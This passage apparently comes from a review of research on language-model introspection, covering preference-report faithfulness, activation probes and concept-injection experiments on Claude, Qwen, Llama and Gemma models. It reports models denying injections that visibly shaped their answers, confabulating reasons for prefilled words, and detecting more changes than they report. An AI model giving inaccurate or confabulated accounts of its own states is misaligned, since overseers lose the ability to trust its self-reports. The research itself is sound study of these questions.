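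In an invented example with two features, Gregor gives a washing machine's noise a weight of −100 and its capacity a weight of 50. Machine A is 20% of the way up the range of noise levels and 40% of the way up the range of capacities, so its score is −20 + 20 = 0. Machine B is at 60% and 100%, so its score is −60 + 50 = −10, and Gregor prefers A. The model gets only the two descriptions and the letter A, and must learn Gregor's weights from many such choices.

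In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models how heavily they had weighed each feature. The reports correlated with the weights that drove the choices at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini, where 1 is a perfect match. Without the fine-tuning, the models' reports were almost unrelated to the new weights (0.10 and −0.01), so the weights could not be guessed from common sense. After further training on examples of accurate reports, the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75 for kinds of choice not used in that training. Reports about preferences the researchers had not instilled also improved, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

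An outsider could not have guessed these weights from a single conversation, but could estimate them by asking the model to make many choices, which is how the researchers measured them. Plunkett and colleagues also pointed out that fine-tuning might have stored a separate fact, such as "I dislike noise", alongside the preference. The model would then be recalling a description of itself that happened to be true. This would be a fourth route, and unlike self-simulation, it could give a wrong answer as soon as the preference changed.

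In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) looked inside models to see whether the choices and reports had a common source. They repeated the experiment with open Qwen3 models and measured *faithfulness*, the correlation between the weights a model reports and those its choices reveal. They trained the models on choices but not on reports.

| Qwen3-32B after | Choices match the intended weights | Reports match the choices |
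|---|---|---|
| 1,000 training steps | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 training steps | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The model learned to choose well long before it could report how it chose. Smaller models learned to choose about as well, but their reports never became faithful. In the models with four and eight billion weights, the reports ended up negatively correlated with the choices, and Atkinson and colleagues could not explain why.

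To find what had changed between the two stages, they removed, layer by layer, the small set of new weights that fine-tuning had added. The later version of the model depended on layers five or six places earlier in the network than the first version did. They hypothesize that a model can put a preference into words only if the preference is available early enough in the network for its existing reporting machinery to use. An experiment with a 14-billion-weight model supports this. The model could not report its preferences when the researchers trained all 40 layers, but did markedly better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20.

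Atkinson and colleagues trained 32 pairs of models, each pair on one new character. In each pair, the model that started from the earlier version was unfaithful, and the one that started from the later version was faithful. The researchers estimated how much each added component contributed to choosing and to reporting, then compared the two patterns. Their average similarity was 0.34 in faithful models and 0.08 in unfaithful ones. Contributions to reporting peaked at layer 38 in both groups, while contributions to choosing peaked at layer 38 in faithful models and layer 49 in unfaithful ones. When the researchers switched on only the components that mattered most for one task, unfaithful models needed 8 to 12 times as many of them as faithful models did to recover a given share of their behaviour on the other task.

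This is good evidence against a separately stored self-description, since a model that recalled one would probably use different components to choose and to report. It suggests that the preference causes both the choice and the report. These models introspect if introspection requires only an accurate report with an internal cause. But the result does not establish a second-order representation, because a single preference can produce both outputs without any part of the network representing it *as* the model's preference.

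The method can't yet certify an individual report. The similarity scores of the two groups overlap, and a faithful model with a low score may be confabulating reports that happen to be correct. All the faithful models in the paired comparison came from the later stage of training, so some other effect of longer training might explain part of the difference.

### Labels that the input gives away

Li Ji-An and colleagues (2025) tried to test a model's access to its activations more directly. They measured the activations while the model read short sentences describing actions, such as telling a crying baby that you love her or that you hate her. They sorted the sentences into two groups by these measurements, showed the model examples with their labels, and asked it to label new sentences. The model did well, which they took as evidence that it can monitor its own activations.

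Singh and colleagues object that although the researchers computed the labels from activations, the model may not have needed activations to work them out. One labelling method used a probe trained to separate acceptable actions from unacceptable ones. A model could therefore do well by judging whether the actions were acceptable, as a person could without access to the network.

To remove this shortcut, Singh and colleagues shuffled the moral labels before training the probe. The probe still defined a specific pattern in the activations, but the pattern no longer corresponded to anything in the sentences. Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion weights then did little better than always giving the more common label would. This control has a weakness, since an arbitrary pattern would be hard for any introspector to detect. A person may notice that she is sad without being able to detect a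 random combination of her neurons.

The second way of labelling used the main direction in which the activations varied, without any moral labels. For these labels, Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on *layer 0*, the numbers that the network looks up for each token before its first layer runs. The classifier had access to the input but none of the network's later computation, and it matched or beat the model's own predictions.

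Singh and colleagues applied the same control to a 2026 study by Noam Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, in which a prompt contradicted something the model knew, for instance by presenting Rome as the capital of France. The researchers measured how strongly the activations favoured each city and sorted each measurement into one of three levels. The model then had to predict the level from examples. Singh and colleagues gave their classifier only the layer-0 numbers for two names, such as "France" and "Rome", with nothing to indicate that the prompt contained an error.

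| | Predicting the strength of the known answer | Predicting the strength of the contradicting answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B itself | 46% | 54% |
| Classifier for Llama | 50% | 55% |
| Gemma 3 27B itself | 48% | 42% |
| Classifier for Gemma | 57% | 50% |

Singh and colleagues suspect that the classifier relies on something as simple as how often each name appears in text. It also learned from more examples than the 30 in the model's prompt, so the fact that it outperformed the models means little. But its accuracy does show that the input contained enough information to perform at this level. The models may still have used their activations, but their success doesn't show that they did.

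Ji-An and colleagues also reported that models could control their activations when asked to imitate one of the labels. Aoki and colleagues point out that a model can do this by writing an obviously kind sentence, because kind words produce the activations that the probe associates with kindness. They therefore made the model repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns. After each turn, the model received a score from 0 to 100, computed from its activations, and had to raise the score without being told what it measured. The design copies experiments in which people learn to enlarge a circle on a screen without being told that its size reflects their brain activity.

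Aoki and colleagues tested four models with three sets of sentences at five depths in the network, using two measures of success. In 45 of these 120 settings, the model's activations ended up further in a given direction when the researchers rewarded that direction than when they rewarded its opposite. This is more than chance would produce, but the effects were all small, and 24 of the 45 came from a single set of sentences. In the main example, the activations drifted in the same direction whether the researchers rewarded that direction, rewarded its opposite or gave random scores. Success would have been strong evidence of privileged control, but the failure is weaker evidence against self-knowledge, because a model might well be able to read a state that it can't discover how to change from a score alone.

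### Whether the answer will be right

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tested whether a model has privileged information about its chances of answering correctly. They trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either that model's own activations or those of a different model reading the same question. The models were versions of Qwen, Llama and Gemma with seven to nine billion weights.

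At first, a model's own activations seemed to predict whether it would answer correctly little better than another model's did. But the models were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones, so if Gemma's activations show that Gemma knows an answer, they will usually be a good guide to whether Llama knows it too. Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked separately at questions that only one of the two models answered correctly. There, the model's own activations gave an advantage of about 5% on factual questions, in all nine combinations of model and dataset, but still gave none on mathematical questions.

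This difference makes sense because whether a model has stored a particular fact depends on its own training, while anyone who can read an equation can see how hard it is. The advantage on facts appeared in the early to middle layers and grew in later ones, as one would expect if the network retrieves the fact gradually.

The selection of questions puts the outside probe at a disadvantage, so the 5% figure needs careful interpretation. That probe has learned to treat Gemma's success as a sign of Llama's, but on these questions one model succeeds exactly when the other fails. This can mislead the probe only if Gemma's activations carry information about Gemma's own success, so the result still indicates that such information exists. As with other probes, though, the model may not use this information when asked whether it knows the answer.

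### Training a model to describe activations

Researchers have tried to turn such information into reports by fine-tuning one model to describe another model's activations in words. According to Barez and colleagues, this usually works better if the describing model starts as a copy of the one it describes, which suggests that the original already had much of what it needed to interpret itself. Singh and colleagues give a simpler explanation: a copy encodes information in the same way as the original, whereas a different model must first learn the original's encoding. On this account, the copy's advantage is not evidence of a special capacity for introspection.

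The descriptions may also depend less on the activations than they appear to. Barez and colleagues report one 2026 study in which tools for reading activations helped agents predict a model's behavior in altered circumstances no better than the transcript alone did. In another study, a system with no access to the model's activations could pass the standard tests of such descriptions. Concept injection prevents a system from passing this way, because the researcher adds a concept directly to the activations and leaves no trace of it in the text.

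## Whether a model can detect changes to its own activations

Researchers who inject a concept into a model's activations know what an accurate self-report would be, because they made the change. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tried this on nine Claude models. The most capable were Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, so the results may not hold for the stronger models of late 2026.

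### Injecting a concept

A typical trial has five steps:

1. The researcher derives a vector, a list of numbers that stands for a concept such as bread. She records the activations at one layer after the model reads "Tell me about bread", then subtracts the average for the same request about 100 other words.
2. She tells the model that she can inject "thoughts" into its mind and will do so in half of the trials.
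3. She multiplies the vector by a chosen strength and adds it to the activations at that layer while the model reads her question and answers it.
4. She asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about.
5. She compares the answers with those from control runs, which use the same text without an injection.

Real layers have thousands of activations, but suppose one had only three, with values of (5, 2, 1) for bread and (3, 2, 2) on average for other words. The vector for bread would be the difference, (2, 0, −1), and at strength 2 the researcher would add (4, 0, −2) to the layer's activations.

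The model cannot detect the injection from the prompt, but it might infer it from its own answer, since a model injected with the bread vector tends to write about bread. Lindsey therefore counted a trial as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, named the concept correctly, and stayed coherent.

Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best strength and the best layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the network. The released models raised no false alarms in 100 control runs. Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal".

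The models usually did not detect weak injections, and strong ones made the injected concept dominate the answer. Sometimes a model denied detecting an injection that had clearly influenced its wording. For example, after an injection of "ocean", one answer stated that there was no injected thought and that the ocean remained calm.

An injection might make a model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. Lindsey tested this with 20 unrelated questions whose correct answer is "no", such as whether people can breathe underwater without equipment. The injections did not produce more "yes" answers. A model might also claim to detect a thought because that lets it talk about the injected concept, such as bread. When the prompt invited Opus 4.1 to discuss any concept if it detected nothing, it still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials.

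### Lindsey's four criteria

Lindsey counts a model's description of its own state as introspective awareness if it meets four criteria:

- **Accuracy.** The description is true.
- **Grounding.** The description depends causally on the state, so a different state would have led to a different description. A model that calls itself a transformer, the usual design for language models, is right, but it may have learned this in training without inspecting anything.
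- **Internality.** The influence does not pass through the model's earlier output. A model that notices it has mentioned bread in each of its last five sentences fails this criterion.
- **Metacognitive representation.** The description comes from an internal representation of the state, and is not just a direct translation of the state into words.

The last criterion excludes a case that meets the other three. Suppose a researcher stimulates a network so that it tends to output "love", then asks what it is thinking about. The model may begin "I am thinking about", as almost any answer would, and then output "love". Its answer is accurate and has an internal cause, but the network may have produced the word without first registering the thought. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* that Adam Morris and Dillon Plunkett call this kind of problem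 *causal bypassing*, because the intervention produces an accurate report without going through the state.

Asking the model whether a vector was injected makes bypassing less likely. A vector for bread has an obvious connection to the word "bread" but none to the idea of having been injected, so the network has to do further computation before it answers "yes". Lindsey regards this as indirect evidence for metacognitive representation but acknowledges that he did not find one in the network.

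### Thoughts, texts and intentions

Lindsey also tested whether models confuse an injected concept with the text they are reading. He injected a concept while a model read an unrelated sentence, then asked it either to repeat the sentence or to give the word it was thinking about. All the models did both well above chance. Lindsey did not find this very surprising, since earlier research had shown that later layers represent more abstract information than the words themselves. Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, but they did much worse without the instruction "Answer immediately".

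Another experiment used a prefill, which is part of a model's reply that the user writes in advance. Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 which word came to mind when it read a sentence, prefilled the answer "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model normally called the word an accident. When he injected the bread vector while the model read the sentence, it was more likely to accept the word as its own and invent a reason for saying it. Injecting the vector after the prefill had no similar effect.

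This suggests that the model checks its earlier activations for signs of what it was about to say. McCarthy wanted a robot to be able to observe its intentions as well as obey them, and this is some evidence that a language model can observe something like an intention. However, the model had not chosen the word and confabulated its explanation, so an answer can depend on a real internal state and still be mostly made up.

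The last experiment tested whether models can control their own activations. Lindsey told models to write out a sentence while thinking, or not thinking, about an unrelated subject such as aquariums. The models' activations resembled the aquarium vector more when they were told to think about aquariums, but in most models the activations still resembled it somewhat when they were told not to. Offering a reward for thinking about the subject worked about as well as an instruction.

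These results are compatible with those of Aoki and colleagues, whose models could hardly control their activations when given only a score, because Lindsey's prompt named the concept. Lindsey points out that parts of the network may carry a word forward from the prompt regardless of the instruction, and that this kind of control may not require introspection.

### Apples

Noticing an injection and naming the concept may be separate abilities. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated Lindsey's main experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Neither model raised a false alarm in the control runs. These were the highest rates at any single layer, counting only coherent answers:

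| | Reports an injection | Names the right concept |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% | 13.9% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% |

Qwen named a specific wrong concept 4,733 times, and 74.8% of those guesses were "apple". "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. Wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words, whatever the injected concept was. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without detecting what it is. When the models do name the right concept, it is because the injection makes them more likely to mention it.

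Two further experiments support this. In Lindsey's prompt, the model acknowledges the explanation with "Ok". Lederman and Mahowald replaced that word with the name of the concept, such as "Bread". This improved naming more than detection at every layer in both models. When they instead stopped the injection before the model began to answer, Qwen named the concept far less often, but detection did not fall in the same way.

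They compare the result with a well-known 1977 argument by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson that people often make up explanations for their own behaviour. On this account, the report "something is unusual" can be introspection even if the rest of the sentence is confabulation. An evaluator should therefore score the two parts separately.

Lederman and Mahowald also found a stronger tendency to answer "yes" than Lindsey had. At many layers, the models were as likely to report an injection when asked about a different model as when asked about themselves. Even at a layer and strength where this problem was small, Qwen said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands. It also answered "yes" in 16.3% of coherent trials when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At such layers it reported injections in itself more often than it made any of these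 false claims, so the bias explains only part of the effect. But a test that uses only simple factual questions as controls can miss the bias.

### How a network arrives at "yes"

Macar and colleagues, whose team included Lindsey, looked for the mechanism in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They found two groups of features:

1. *Evidence carriers* become active soon after the layer with the injection. There are hundreds of thousands of them, and each responds to changes in a particular direction.
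2. *Gates* appear in later layers and promote the answer "no". They are most active when there is no injection, and the evidence carriers suppress them.

The model therefore answers "no" unless enough evidence turns the gates off. When Macar and colleagues reset the gates to their values from a control run, the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the gates' values from injected runs into runs without an injection, the model reported an injection up to 25.1% of the time. Claude 3.5 Haiku's default refusal works similarly, except that the features that suppress it respond to familiar names.

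The researchers also tested whether some concept vectors simply push the model towards "yes". If so, adding the difference between two concept vectors and subtracting it should have opposite effects, and at most one should produce a detection. But for 23.3% of pairs of easily detected concepts, both did. The model apparently detected departures from normal in either direction.

Before post-training, Gemma reported an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. To find out when the ability to detect injections appears, Macar and colleagues tested OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers had released copies from each stage of training. The ability first appeared with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the better one. Training only on the better answers did not produce it. The topics of the pairs hardly mattered, so the model did not need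 examples about introspection.

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026, *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*) asked models where a concept had been injected. The prompt lists ten labelled words, and the researchers inject a concept at one of them or at none. The model must answer with the right label or "none". Only its first token counts, so it can't use its own answer as a clue. Picking a label at random would be right 10% of the time.

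| | Right position, with an injection | "None", without an injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 88% |

These averages cover six ways of labelling the words, some of which gave poor results. When the labels were digits in a random order, Llama correctly answered "none" only 13% of the time. The researchers also chose the 300 concepts that the models had located best in earlier trials, so the rates do not apply to concepts in general.

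Two small groups of attention heads, which carry information between tokens, accounted for most of the models' ability to report an injection's position. One group influenced whether the models reported a position, and the other influenced which position they reported. Zou and colleagues copied the first group's output from a run with an injection at one word, and the second group's output from a run with an injection at a different word. The models then named the word from the second group's run 38–40% of the time and the word from the first group's run 3–5% of the time. When the first group had its output from a run without an injection, the models often answered "none", even though the second group still carried the position.

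Macar and colleagues had found no single attention head that mattered much. The two studies used different models and different tasks, because reporting a position requires the network to move information from one of ten words to the end of the prompt. Lindsey likewise suspected that models have several narrow mechanisms for different kinds of self-report rather than a single general mechanism.

### Detections that models do not report

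Models detect more injections than they report. Macar and colleagues suspected that post-training teaches models to deny having thoughts, so they edited Gemma's activations to remove the direction associated with refusing requests. At one injection strength, the detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and the false alarm rate rose from 0% to 7.3%.

They also trained a single vector that, when added to the network permanently, raised detection by 75 percentage points. It raised the rate at which the model both detected and named concepts that were not in the training data by 55 points, without false alarms. They think the vector mainly makes the model more assertive when there is something to report. They also cite work by Joshua Fonseca Rivera and David Africa, who trained models to detect up to 95.5% of injections and name 71.2% of the concepts. This kind of training may create a new mechanism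 for the task, so the results are weaker evidence about what models can do without it.

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found the same suppression in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. They injected a concept while the model processed the first part of a conversation and stopped before asking about it. To answer correctly, the model had to use what remained in its stored activations. The researchers measured the probability it gave to "yes".

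When the prompt only described the procedure, an injection raised this probability from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the prompt also included a summary of Lindsey's results and a document explaining how a model could access its earlier activations, an injection raised it from 0.8% to 39.9%. After an injection, the later layers strongly favoured "yes", but the last two or three layers weakened the signal.

Other prompts did as well as an accurate description of introspection, or better, so these results don't establish that such a description helps a model to introspect. In this table, accuracy is the average of the rates for runs with and without an injection, so guessing gives 50%.

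| What the prompt stated | Added text | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The researchers changed the activations (true) | none | 50% |
| The researchers changed the activations (true) | document on introspection | 70% |
| The researchers retrained the weights (false) | document on introspection | 84% |
| Some concept may seem more salient | none | 68% |
| Some concept may seem more salient | meaningless filler | 84% |

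The document had the opposite effect on Llama 3.3 70B, whose accuracy fell from 75.2% to 37.9%. The false statement about retraining did not hurt Qwen's performance, which suggests that Qwen could not tell what kind of change the researchers had made. Developers can't conclude from a single prompt that a model is unable to detect such changes.

Qwen could often pick the injected concept from a list of nine. With the best prompt, it identified "programming" almost every time but never identified "cats" or "bread". Pearson-Vogel and colleagues take this as evidence that the model also has access to the injected content. Lederman and Mahowald object that injecting a concept makes it more likely to appear in any answer, so the model could choose correctly without recognising anything. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

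### Injected concepts and manipulated prompts

In Lindsey's main experiment, a model's state is unusual in exactly the trials where the experimenter has changed its activations, so a model that detects only that something is unusual will do as well as one that detects the change itself. To distinguish these two abilities, Singh and colleagues added a third kind of trial, in which they left the activations alone but added about twenty lines to the prompt telling the model that it was obsessed with a concept such as sushi.

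When the only options were "injection" and "no injection", Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B gave few false alarms in ordinary control runs and detected some real injections, as Claude had. But they also reported injections when the researchers had manipulated only the prompt. Gemma 3 27B did so in 48.5% of these trials but detected only 10.9% of real injections.

Singh and colleagues then added "prompt manipulation" as a third option. With one wording, Llama 3.1 70B gave these answers:

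| What the researchers did | "Nothing" | "Injection" | "Prompt manipulation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66% | 12% | 22% |
| Injected a concept | 22% | 40% | 38% |
| Manipulated the prompt | 55% | 17% | 28% |

After a real injection, the model named the prompt as the cause almost as often as it reported the injection. With different wording, it performed near chance. Singh and colleagues conclude that these reports may reflect general sensitivity to irregularities and do not show that models track interventions on their activations.

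The table also shows a weakness of the test. Llama reported "nothing" in 55% of the trials with a manipulated prompt, although it could have detected the manipulation by reading the prompt, without any introspection. It may have trouble with the task itself, so its confusion about real injections is weaker evidence about its ability to introspect. Still, Llama was more than twice as likely to report an injection when there was one as when the prompt was the cause, so its answers carried some information about the source.

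Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an anomaly can be the first stage of introspection rather than an alternative to it. They count a report as introspective if an internal change causes it by an internal route and the network does more than translate the change into an answer.

Zou and colleagues also deny that their models respond to any irregularity at all. Random vectors of the same size as the concept vectors produced no more reports than control runs did, and the models located them less often than chance. Lindsey found that random vectors could trigger reports in Opus 4.1, but only at a much higher strength and in 9 of 100 trials. These results are good evidence against a detector that measures only the size of a change. They do not rule out a detector for meaningful but out-of-place concepts, which might also respond to a prompt about an obsession with sushi. The comparison also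 favours the concept vectors, because Zou and colleagues selected them for being easy to locate but did not select the random vectors.

In another control, Zou and colleagues replaced one of the ten words with the name of the concept and injected nothing. The models picked out that word at most about 11% of the time, so they did not mistake the written concept for an injected one. But the ten words were already unrelated to each other, so replacing one with another unrelated word would hardly have seemed odd.

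Another reply is that a system can monitor its state without knowing what caused it. A person can notice that she is dizzy without knowing why, and McCarthy's robot could know that its battery was low without knowing what had drained it. A manipulated prompt also changes the activations, so a model that reports something unusual may be right about its state and wrong only about the cause. Singh and colleagues accept that a system could monitor itself without knowing the source of a change, or identify the source without monitoring itself. Their test is therefore a fair objection to the claim that models know when somebody has altered their activations, but it does not show that models cannot monitor their states.

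### Representing a state as a state

Singh and colleagues' more basic objection is that even a model that passed their test could be detecting interventions reliably without the second-order representation they require for introspection in the strong sense.

Suppose a program prints "my activations were altered" whenever the overall size of its activations exceeds a threshold. The program may be right every time, and the cause of its report is internal. But its behavior can be fully explained by an ordinary detector connected to a sentence, and it doesn't need to represent the activations *as* activations. This also weakens Lindsey's indirect argument for his fourth criterion, since the program answers a question about alteration without translating a concept directly into a word.

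An ordinary program only uses the values in its memory, whereas a reflective program, such as one written in 3-Lisp, can also obtain descriptions of those values. A language model always uses its activations, so the question is whether it also has something like a description of them.

They do not offer a decisive test, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes one thing a representation of another. But they list three kinds of evidence that would help:

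- **Generalisation.** A state that represents "my processing is abnormal" should respond to different kinds of abnormality.
- **Use.** Later parts of the network should treat the state as information about the model's own processing, for example by making its answers more cautious.
- **Separation from the cue.** If the state is supposed to represent an intervention, it should respond to interventions that leave the size of the activations unchanged, and not to large activations without an intervention.

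The existing experiments provide a little of this evidence. In Gemma, injections of many concepts lead to the same gates, which is a limited form of generalisation. Zou and colleagues' tests with random vectors show that detection is somewhat separate from the size of the change. There is less evidence that models use what they detect, because most of the experiments measure only the answer to a direct question. Lindsey's prefill experiment comes closest, since the model used its earlier activations to decide whether to disown a word, without being told to examine them. He suggests that a circuit may simply compare the word with what the network had been about to output. Such a circuit would usefully check the model's own processing, but it might not contain what Singh and colleagues would call a second-order representation.

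The disagreement is partly about what "introspection" means. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that Lindsey and the others define it by what a model can do, and object mainly to the stronger interpretation that a phrase like "introspective awareness" suggests. If introspection requires only an accurate self-report with an internal cause, the detections in the better-controlled experiments qualify, though they are unreliable and occur in an artificial situation. Nobody has yet shown that a language model introspects in the stronger sense.

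Singh and colleagues use an argument from the philosopher William Ramsey to decide when to call a state a representation. Ramsey holds that calling it one should explain something that a simple causal description leaves out. They give the example of a bimetallic strip, the part of a thermostat that bends as the temperature changes. Calling the strip a representation of temperature adds little unless the system uses it as a stand-in for temperature. McCarthy's rule for ascribing beliefs to a thermostat was similar.

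Singh and colleagues do not cite McCarthy, and they give no source for their analogy with reflective programs. They cite a great deal of psychology and philosophy, including J. David Smith's research on whether animals monitor their own uncertainty, but not Brian Cantwell Smith, who designed 3-Lisp. Lindsey cites philosophers and consciousness researchers such as David Rosenthal, Ned Block and David Chalmers. The papers by Macar and colleagues and by Zou and colleagues cite only machine learning research. None of these four papers cites logic-based AI, although researchers in that field had asked decades earlier what a program would need to observe its own state.
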